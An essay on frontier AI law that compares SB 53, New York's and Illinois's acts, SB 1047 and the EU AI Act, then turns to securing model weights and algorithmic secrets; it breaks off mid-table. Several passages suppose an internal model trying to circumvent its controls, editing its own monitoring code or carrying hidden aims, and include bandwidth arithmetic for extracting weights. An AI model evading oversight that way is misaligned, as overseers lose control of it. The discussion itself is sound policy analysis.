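# Organization-wide risks and the reach of model-triggered AI laws

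## How model-triggered AI laws work and which risks lie in the company

A model-triggered AI law applies to a company because the company has trained, or is training, an artificial intelligence model with certain properties. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, as the property that triggers the law. As a rough rule, models trained with more compute have been more capable. Compute is also a practical trigger because a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained and tested.

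These laws target frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The American statutes descend from California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he questioned whether a threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations used to develop a model or on the system's actual risks, and he warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

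A year later, on September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It kept the kind of threshold he had questioned, at the same 10^26 operations, but imposed fewer duties. *California's SB 53*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, lists the provisions that were dropped: a mandatory ability to shut models down, safety duties that applied before training, yearly outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties tied to the cost of compute.

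New York narrowed its bill in a similar way. The Future of Privacy Forum reported at the time that the bill sent to Governor Kathy Hochul covered developers that spent more than $100 million on compute and forbade the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill's obligations were broad and not specific enough, and the amendments brought it into line with California's Act. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026)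 describes as the third such state law and the first to require independent audits.

### Trigger, duty and event

A law of this kind has four parts: the trigger, which is the fact that brings someone under the law; the person who owes the duty; what the duty requires; and the event that makes it fall due. Two duties in SB 53 show how these parts can be separate from one another. The policy archive AGORA provides the law's text in *California SB 53* (2025).

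Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The model's training compute determines whether this duty applies. The report includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

The same Act requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. The duty still requires that a qualifying model exist, but its timing depends on the schedule and not on a model's release.

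A model-triggered law imposes no duties on a company with no qualifying model, finished or in training, however carelessly its managers run it. Once a company has such a model, whether the law reaches its security or its internal decisions depends mainly on the duties the law sets out. Some critics nonetheless argue that model-triggered laws cannot reach dangers that lie in the company, and they propose triggers such as research spending instead.

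### The five laws compared

The three state statutes share most of their wording and differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and outside checks. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow SB 53 almost line for line. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three together as a de facto national standard, since developers operate their models in those states and across the country. That description fits the framework duty, but it fits the audit duty less well because only Illinois requires audits.

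SB 1047 imposed duties before training began, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A developer first had to put reasonable cybersecurity in place, including against sophisticated attackers, build the ability to shut the model down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. Further duties applied before the developer used the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so they covered internal use as well as release. The developer could not use or release the model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. None of the three enacted state laws contains such a prohibition.

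Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models, and the Act has no revenue test. Article 55 requires the "provider", the company that places the model on the EU market, to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure.

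| Law and status | Trigger | Main duties and when they fall due | Highest civil penalty | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Model over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost; also some large fine-tuned versions | Before training: security, shutdown ability, safety protocol. Before internal use or release: risk assessment, safeguards. Yearly: outside audit. Within 72 hours: incident report | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | AGORA |
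| California SB 53. In force since January 1, 2026 | Model over 10^26 operations; for the heavier duties, also company revenue over $500 million | Continuing: follow a published framework, protect whistleblowers. At release: transparency report. Every three months by default: internal-use summary. Within 15 days: incident report | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended. In force from January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Much as SB 53, without a whistleblower section. Within 72 hours: incident report. Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state: ownership and contact statement | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | New York State Senate |
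| Illinois SB 315. Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Much as SB 53. Within 72 hours: incident report. Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state: ownership and contact statement. Yearly: independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Applicable since August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 on the Act's original timetable | Model over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it: notify the Commission. From placing on the EU market: evaluate, mitigate, secure. Without undue delay: incident report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Regulation 2024/1689 |

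The maximum penalties differ by orders of magnitude. SB 1047 applied to newly trained models that cost more than $100 million in compute, so its maximum for a first serious violation would have been at least about $10 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its heavier duties. Penalties for multiple violations can add up, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. The European maximum would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover.

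SB 53's framework duty, internal-use summaries and whistleblower rules apply even before a model is released. The Future of Privacy Forum's description of the law as focused on the deployment stage understates these duties, though it is right in comparison with SB 1047, whose pre-training duties SB 53 dropped. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in the state. The statement lists only the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and people for officials to contact.

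### Whom SB 53 covers

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. For example, if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. Operations are counted separately for each model, so a company's experiments on separate smaller models are not added together.

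A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, such a model and has used or intends to use that much compute. Coverage therefore starts with the training run, but it is less clear which duties apply at that stage. Large developers must adopt a framework that applies to their "frontier models", and the definition of a frontier model is in the past tense. Read literally, a company halfway through its first qualifying run is a frontier developer that has no frontier model yet. This problem doesn't arise for a company that already has an older model above the compute threshold. Illinois legislators left out the words about intended compute, so it is even less clear how their Act applies early in a run.

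The definition also depends on how much compute the person has used. This seems to exclude a small firm that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model, even if the original training run was far above the threshold. SB 1047 addressed this case explicitly, with a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. This is a hybrid trigger because it requires both a qualifying model and a qualifying company. A small frontier laboratory counts as large if its parent's revenue exceeds the threshold. A start-up that raises billions from investors but sells almost nothing does not, whatever it trains. If it is a frontier developer, it must still report critical safety incidents (four kinds of serious event that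 the Act defines), publish a basic transparency report at release and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the Act sets no fine for a start-up that breaches these duties, although its employees can sue over retaliation.

"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing it with outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count. A company that finished a model in January could use it on its own code for eight months and let outside testers examine it in the summer. Its transparency report would not be due until it released the model in September.

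Most of the Act's duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a two-part definition. First, the developer's conduct must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Second, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both parts, although the Future of Privacy Forum presents the death toll and the kinds of conduct as alternatives.

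The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a narrow set of harms but a wide range of conduct. It includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so an unreleased model stored on a company's servers can be a source of catastrophic risk under the Act. The definition does not cover a badly run company whose failings could not plausibly lead to harm on that scale.

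The 10^26 compute threshold may become outdated if developers learn to get more from less compute. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking into account how far outsiders can verify that a company is covered, but only the legislature can act on its advice. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation.

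### The duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53's central duty requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which developers often call a safety framework. This document explains how the company manages catastrophic risk and must describe its approach to ten matters. Several concern models directly, such as capability thresholds, mitigations and the use of outside assessors. Others concern the organization: security practices for unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, and the risks of internal use. The company must also describe how it reviews its assessments before deciding to release a model or use one extensively internally.

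The company must then follow the framework it writes. Suppose the framework requires two people to approve any copying of model weights to a new server. SB 53 has no such rule, but if engineers routinely skip the second approval, the company violates its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The legislature found in the Act that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The Act makes these voluntary promises enforceable and leaves most of the technical choices to people who know the systems.

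The weakness is that the company sets its own standard. SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each matter, but has no general test of whether the approach is good enough. If the company had promised only "appropriate" controls on copying weights, the Attorney General would have a much harder case, so lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises. SB 1047 required the protocol to be specific and objective enough for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. SB 53 has no such clause. New York legislators moved slightly back toward SB 1047's approach by requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter.

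A company can also weaken its framework. It may make a material change at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the example, managers could delete the two-person rule and explain why, and single approvals would then be lawful. A company breaches its duty if it quietly departs from its framework, but if it openly weakens the framework, the main constraint is the reaction of the public, customers and staff.

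### Risks that lie in the company

A risk is company-level if it can differ between two companies holding the same model, because it depends on how each is run. None of the five laws uses the term, but the comparison is a useful test. If two developers have identical weights and the model can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, it can do so at both companies, so that capability is a property of the model. The risk of theft is company-level, because thieves might be able to copy the weights from one developer in an afternoon but need years of effort to copy them from the other.

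Six kinds of risk pass the test. Security, the most familiar, is how well a company protects its weights, infrastructure and algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. Insider risk comes from employees and contractors who already have access and might steal, sabotage or secretly alter a model. Internal use covers what a developer lets its models do before release, or without ever releasing them. Research direction is the choice of what to work on, such as how much effort goes into automating AI research and how much into methods of control. Safety culture concerns whether staff raise problems and managers act on them. Governance concerns whether a board, or anyone else with authority, is able and willing to stop a project.

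These kinds of risk overlap. An outside thief may recruit an insider, and a poor culture makes all the others worse. At least one kind, internal use, also depends on the model. Suppose two developers have the same unreleased model, a strong programmer that can work unattended for hours. One runs it on an isolated cluster, logs its actions and has engineers review each change before it goes anywhere. The other gives it standing permission to edit the code that trains the next model and the software that monitors its own behavior. If the model tries to get around its controls, the first company will probably notice, while the second may have given it the access it needs. If both companies instead had a weak model that could barely complete a line of code, the second company's lax permissions would still be poor practice but would no longer threaten much. Internal use becomes dangerous when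 a company runs a capable model under lax controls, so there is some reason for a rule about it to address both the model and the controls. SB 53 does so in its framework clause, which covers catastrophic risk from internal use and mentions the case of a model circumventing oversight.

### Degrees of reach

A law can cover security or governance without requiring much, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of coverage. The law may not address the matter at all, may require only disclosure, may require the company to follow its own published plan, or may set the standard itself. SB 53 has provisions of the last three kinds and does not address some matters at all.

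SB 53 does not address which research projects a developer should pursue or avoid. A company might mention the subject in its framework, but it is not required to.

The transparency report's clause on outside evaluators, for example, requires disclosure but no outside testing. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarize the extent to which third parties were involved in assessing it. A company that involved none can comply by saying so, though readers can draw their own conclusions and competitors may feel some pressure.

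Under the clause on "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", the company chooses its own practices and describes them in its framework, and the general duty to comply makes them binding. Two developers can therefore have very different legal obligations under the same clause, and the one with the more careful framework has more to lose by breaking it.

The Act's changes to the Labor Code are the best example of a standard set by law. A frontier developer may not retaliate against an employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents who discloses, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least quarterly.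 The company cannot remove these requirements by revising its framework. They govern how a firm is run, and they apply because the firm has trained, or started to train, a model of a certain size.

Even a detailed legal standard may go unexamined for years if no outsider checks compliance. The Illinois Act, by contrast, requires outside audits of commitments that the company writes itself. From 2028, an independent third party must examine each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency requirements. The auditor must have access to unredacted material and must also assess the developer's internal controls, including the standing of the senior staff responsible. The auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. Because the developer still writes the plan, an audit can find that it complied with a weak one.

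## The argument that model-based rules miss company-level risks

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers based on facts about the companies, such as their spending on AI research, rather than facts about their models. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the paper in July 2025, twelve weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so the paper's main example of a model-based law is the vetoed SB 1047.

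The paper claims that training compute is a poor way to decide whom a law covers, and that duties about models leave out dangers that do not come from models. Either claim could be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse. Even with a perfect measure of how dangerous a model is, a law that regulated only models would not cover the risk from a disloyal engineer with a password. Conversely, a law with a crude compute trigger could still require the company to vet the engineer.

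### Training compute as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on proxies, but they object to compute thresholds. No research has found that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, and most supporters of SB 1047 defended the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4 and its competitors. A compute threshold makes the most sense if a model's capabilities depend mainly on training compute.

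In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They base this partly on a paper from Microsoft researchers that put the model at about 100 billion parameters, a figure they warn could be wrong. A few months later, o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. A model with skills useful for cyberattacks could therefore fall below the threshold while a larger, less capable one exceeded it.

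These models also do better on many tasks when they use more computation while answering. A count of training operations leaves out this computation, which is called inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the gap with a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or tries many answers. The second model's training compute would be one hundredth of the American threshold. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and a British code of practice attach no obligations to inference. The three state statutes also count only training operations.

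Part of this criticism depends on how Ball and Ramakrishnan define "training compute", which they limit to the compute spent before reinforcement learning and other late stages of training. SB 53 counts those stages, so a company cannot avoid the law merely by moving its spending into them. Ball and Ramakrishnan put these late stages at 10 to 20 percent of the training budget, up from roughly 1 percent when legislators first proposed compute thresholds. But SB 53 still excludes inference, and if reinforcement learning adds more capability per operation than earlier training did, the same total will over time correspond to a more capable model.

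Legislators must also decide what counts toward the threshold when a developer trains a model on data generated by other models, when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, or when a future model keeps learning after its release. In the hardest case the paper describes, a company uses a covered model to discover a more efficient architecture, and that discovery lets it train a new model that stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but in too many ways. Different states may choose different answers, developers may arrange their training to stay just below the threshold, and officials may then have to audit training practices in great detail, with little gain in safety.

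The European Commission answered several of these questions in guidelines that Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) dates to July 18, eleven days after the paper appeared. The European Commission (2025) tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It doesn't have to count failed experiments in generating data, or research that only taught its staff better methods. It also doesn't have to count the compute used to train a larger "parent" model when it distills a smaller one, which means training the smaller model to imitate the parent.

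These rules show that regulators can administer a compute threshold, but they also support some of the criticism. The distillation rule makes it easier for a very capable small model to stay below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so a provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 10.4 × 10^24, which is above the European threshold. The exclusion for research covers lessons "learnt by humans", but it is unclear whether it also covers discoveries made by a model.

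Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that the measure is crude. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk but describes it as useful because it is relatively easy to measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that an earlier critic, Sara Hooker, neglects the function a threshold can and should have in regulation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes that function as selecting models for closer attention, including capability evaluations and incident monitoring. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto reached a similar position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), concluding that policymakers should not use compute alone and that it may work best as a cheap initial filter.

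A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of this too. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and such properties would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Companies would also have a reason not to test for them, because a developer that found deception in its model would fall under the law, while a competitor that never ran the test would not. This objection is strong, and it helps explain why legislators keep basing laws on a number that a company cannot avoid knowing.

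The o1-mini problem is a serious defect in a law that imposes duties model by model, because the duties don't apply to the small model. It is less serious for company-level risks if the duties cover the whole company, since one model above the threshold then brings the company in, however many capable small models it also trains. In that case, the compute trigger fails completely only for a company whose models all fall below the threshold.

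### Five dangers outside the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim about duties is more ambitious. They write that requirements about models, "by their very nature", will not address some of the risky activity at the frontier, and they support this with several examples. A useful test of whether each example is a company-level risk is whether the danger would differ between two companies that held the same models.

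Their first example is the theft of an algorithmic secret. Suppose two developers have identical models, and each has discovered a training method that would let a competitor match them at a tenth of the cost. One developer describes the method in a document that every employee can open, while the other limits it to a dozen people. A foreign government is more likely to get the method from the first company, and could then train powerful models of its own without copying the weights. The paper argues that legislators who tried to regulate dangerous algorithms directly would struggle to define them in advance and might reveal valuable secrets in the attempt. That is a good objection to a statutory list of algorithms, but a much weaker one to a rule that each company must identify and protect its own most valuable methods.

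In the next example, a developer fails to vet its staff, and an employee sabotages its internal safety systems. Again, the two companies could have the same models but face very different risks, because only one hired the saboteur. As with internal use, the amount of harm still depends on how capable the models are.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that secretly abolishes a core internal governance mechanism, such as a committee with the power to delay a release. Abolishing the committee does not change the model, which still passes the same tests. The danger comes later, when an engineer reports a worrying result and nobody has the authority to act on it. This is perhaps the best of the five examples, because no examination of the model would reveal the change.

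Developers are building systems that break a complex task into parts and assign each part to a separate model. The paper asks whether hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train, and they may not be. But two companies that run the same system in the same way face much the same risk, and a customer with enough access could assemble a similar system. The example is therefore stronger evidence that compute thresholds for single models measure the wrong thing than that the danger lies in the company. A law could respond by requiring tests of whole systems.

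In the last example, a company has a powerful autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some. An evaluator who tested them separately might clear both, because neither combines the knowledge with the ability to act on it. Suppose two companies each have this pair. One keeps the weaker model on an isolated machine, while the other lets its agent consult any model on the internal network. Only the second company has created a danger, so the risk is company-level. It also depends on the models, because removing either one would end the danger. Testing the two together would reveal it, but an outside evaluator would first have to learn that the company had both, and the weaker model might be too small to meet any compute threshold.

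### Banks and drugs

American law regulates many financial institutions as whole organizations, and the requirements depend on characteristics such as size. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Drug regulation, by contrast, starts with the product. A company seeks approval for a particular drug, and the requirements apply first to that drug.

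Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how each kind of risk arises. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A drug that has left the factory usually cannot become riskier because of what the manufacturer does afterwards. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year, while financial products change quickly. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking in both respects.

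A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the model's instructions, filters, tools or weights at any time. Outsiders keep finding new prompts that bypass the model's safeguards and new ways to hide instructions in web pages it reads, so its safety depends on how well the company monitors and responds. If a company uses a model with hidden faulty aims to build later models or monitor its own security, those models and defenses may be compromised too. When hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on the same system, its failure could disrupt much of the economy, as the failure of a large bank can.

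The comparison fits less well once a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can no longer monitor or recall the copies, so the model resembles a drug that has left the factory, except that users can alter it. The model's capabilities at release then matter more than how carefully the developer behaves afterwards. Bank supervisors also have long experience of how banks fail and standard measures, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its risky assets, but there is no equivalent measure of how well an AI company guards against insiders.

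Drug regulation is also less confined to products than the contrast suggests. American drug makers must follow rules on manufacturing practice, and the Food and Drug Administration inspects their plants. Making drugs triggers these rules, but they govern how a company runs its factories, trains its staff and keeps its records.

The financial comparison has since influenced proposals for AI. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. The Cato Institute cites the body that regulates American securities brokers as an example of a framework that keeps pace with its industry. Whoever designs an AI version will still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers, and could base that on their models, their spending or both.

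### From "model-triggered" to "cannot reach"

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument succeeds against a law whose duties all concern models. If a statute required developers only to test each model trained with more than 10^26 operations for certain capabilities and publish the results, a company could comply fully while leaving its secrets unguarded, hiring without background checks and dissolving its safety committee.

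But a law triggered by a model can impose duties that extend beyond models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. They describe a statute that would apply to any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 operations and would regulate the company's risky activities in general. They also mention a trigger that requires both such a model and a certain level of spending. They say such laws could cover governance procedures and the detection of insider threats. They call the design a "sensible, intermediate step" but do not discuss it further.

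Later in the paper, they write that a company-based framework can address governance, algorithmic secrets and insider threats in a way "that a model-based regulatory framework cannot". This is nearly true by definition if "model-based" describes the content of the duties, but if it describes what triggers them, the claim is false, as their own example shows. The paper uses the term in both senses, so a reader can easily mistake an argument about one for an argument about the other.

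SB 53's trigger closely resembles the combined one they had described, but uses revenue instead of spending. Its framework clause covers several matters that "cannot" would exclude, including internal governance. The law also covers insider threats, since its clause on unreleased weights applies to tampering or transfer by "internal or external parties", according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the framework as "enterprise-wide". A company would break the law if it quietly dissolved a safety committee that its framework promised, but probably not if the framework never mentioned the committee.

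The European rules are another counterexample. A model triggers them, but Article 55's requirement of adequate cybersecurity also covers physical infrastructure, and the Commission anticipates in its guidelines that officials will assess a provider's measures on accountability and governance processes.

SB 53's weaknesses often don't come from its trigger. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This overlooks Europe's cybersecurity rule but is a fair criticism of the American statutes. Legislators could have required adequacy and kept the same compute threshold. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower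 protections. Neither change concerned how the law identifies a frontier developer. The clause on protecting weights also omits algorithmic secrets, which legislators could have added in a few words without changing the trigger.

Some of the criticism still applies to hybrids, because they don't cover a company with no qualifying model, and a company that discovers a more efficient training method is less likely to have one. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to produce frontier capabilities with only 3 × 10^25 operations. It may now have the most valuable secret in the industry, but SB 53 would not apply to it because none of its models reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations.

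References to models can also narrow the duties of a company that the law covers. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that involve a frontier model. If a large developer covered by the law ran hundreds of small models together, and none of them had passed the compute threshold, the harm they caused would fall outside the definition. The incident in the biological example could fall within it, because the powerful agent involved would probably be a frontier model.

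Duties that apply when a model is released also require someone to decide what counts as a new model. This is difficult because developers fine-tune and combine existing models, and surround them with software that gives them tools and memory. Requiring a full report after every small change would be unworkable, but a looser rule could miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies disclose at regular intervals whether any of their models or systems have gained major capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and report especially risky decisions in between. SB 53's transparency report has the problem they describe, but the law's internal-use summaries largely avoid it because they are due on a regular schedule.

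### The case for rules about models

The main reason to keep models in the law is that their capabilities largely determine how bad an accident, theft or misuse could be. Four of the five examples would be minor at a company with weak models, and the fifth, the stolen secret, is alarming because the thief could use it to build strong ones. Even a well-run company could publish the weights of a model that helps amateurs make a weapon, if its staff misjudged what the model could do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats both capabilities and compute as imperfect proxies for risk, but considers capabilities the closer one.

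Models are also easier to test than companies. Two teams can give a model the same tasks and compare results, and Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to reproduce a developer's evaluations. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether a board would stop a profitable project. Model tests also have limits. The Commission expects that outside evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model. But inspectors have even fewer agreed methods for judging a company's hiring or decision-making.

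Rules about models can also be easier to limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold imposes a low, targeted burden because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that while scale was the main source of progress, regulators could roughly predict a new model's abilities and could follow the companies involved by tracking chips and energy. A company's security, hiring and management go on every day, and a duty to run them safely could justify questions about almost anything, which burdens the company and gives officials more discretion. However, the advantage of narrow rules shrinks as developers start to update their models continuously and gain more from inference.

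A law can also base a company's obligations on evaluations of its models. It might require strict background checks and tighter control of weights once tests show that a model gives real help with weapons, and require much less of a company whose models do not. Such a law would still need a separate rule for algorithmic secrets, because a training method can be worth stealing before anyone has used it to build a model that evaluators can test.

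## Security of model weights, algorithms and infrastructure

Outsiders who break into a frontier developer may want its model weights, its algorithmic secrets or its infrastructure, meaning the data centers, servers, cloud accounts and software it uses to train and run its models. An attacker who controls the infrastructure may be able to sabotage a training run, alter a finished model or copy anything stored on the servers. Many defenses against outsiders also work against employees, who already have access.

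### Why safeguards don't survive theft

A developer that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on servers it controls. It can then filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. None of these controls work on a stolen copy, because the thief runs it on other machines. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, called unrestricted misuse of stolen weights "eminently feasible". A thief needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The thief also needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

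The developer cannot recall a stolen model either. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites press reports about models from Mistral and Meta. The stolen version might also be more dangerous than the public one. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, notes that developers commonly keep "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safeguards, for research and testing, and argues that these internal models need stronger security than the public product. A law that required excellent safeguards on released products but ignored security would therefore leave a large gap.

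### What a stolen method is worth

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method gives the thief no model to run at first but could improve every model they train afterwards.

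"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years ahead needs about an eighth of the compute that a rival does. If the rival steals those methods, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations might take only 1.25 × 10^25, well below the American compute threshold. Theft can therefore also make the compute trigger in these laws less effective.

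A thief who steals a training method still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. A small criminal group probably has none of these, although it could sell the method to someone who has them. Weights are therefore useful to a wider range of thieves, while training methods may be worth more to a rival company or a government.

### Two hours for the weights, an instant for the recipe

Limits on outgoing data protect weights because weights are large. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, fills one terabyte and takes about 2.2 hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. A training recipe of a few pages might fill 20 kilobytes and would take less than a thousandth of a second to copy over the same connection.

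If the company limits all traffic leaving the servers to one megabit per second, copying the weights takes about 93 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Copying the recipe at that speed takes a sixth of a second. To make that take a day, the company would have to limit traffic to less than two bits per second, which would make the connection unusable for work. The recipe probably also exists in documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, which a limit on server traffic doesn't protect.

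Anthropic announced bandwidth controls of this kind for Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company's systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expects the bandwidth limits to eventually be low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected.

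However, a commercial model has to send answers to its customers, so the limit cannot be arbitrarily low. If 10,000 people each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the answers total 16 megabits per second. An attacker who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers at that rate would need less than six days to extract them. This may help explain why RAND found that its experts disagreed heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them very useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate use.

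Traffic limits don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the company also needs physical security. They also don't prevent distillation, in which an outsider collects a model's answers through the public product and trains another model to imitate them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the attacker a system should be able to stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to attack model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. They estimated which attackers could use each method and drew up a list of defenses for each level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes of attacker, with the staff and budgets shown here.

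| Level | Attackers it should stop | What one operation can draw on | Examples of added defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
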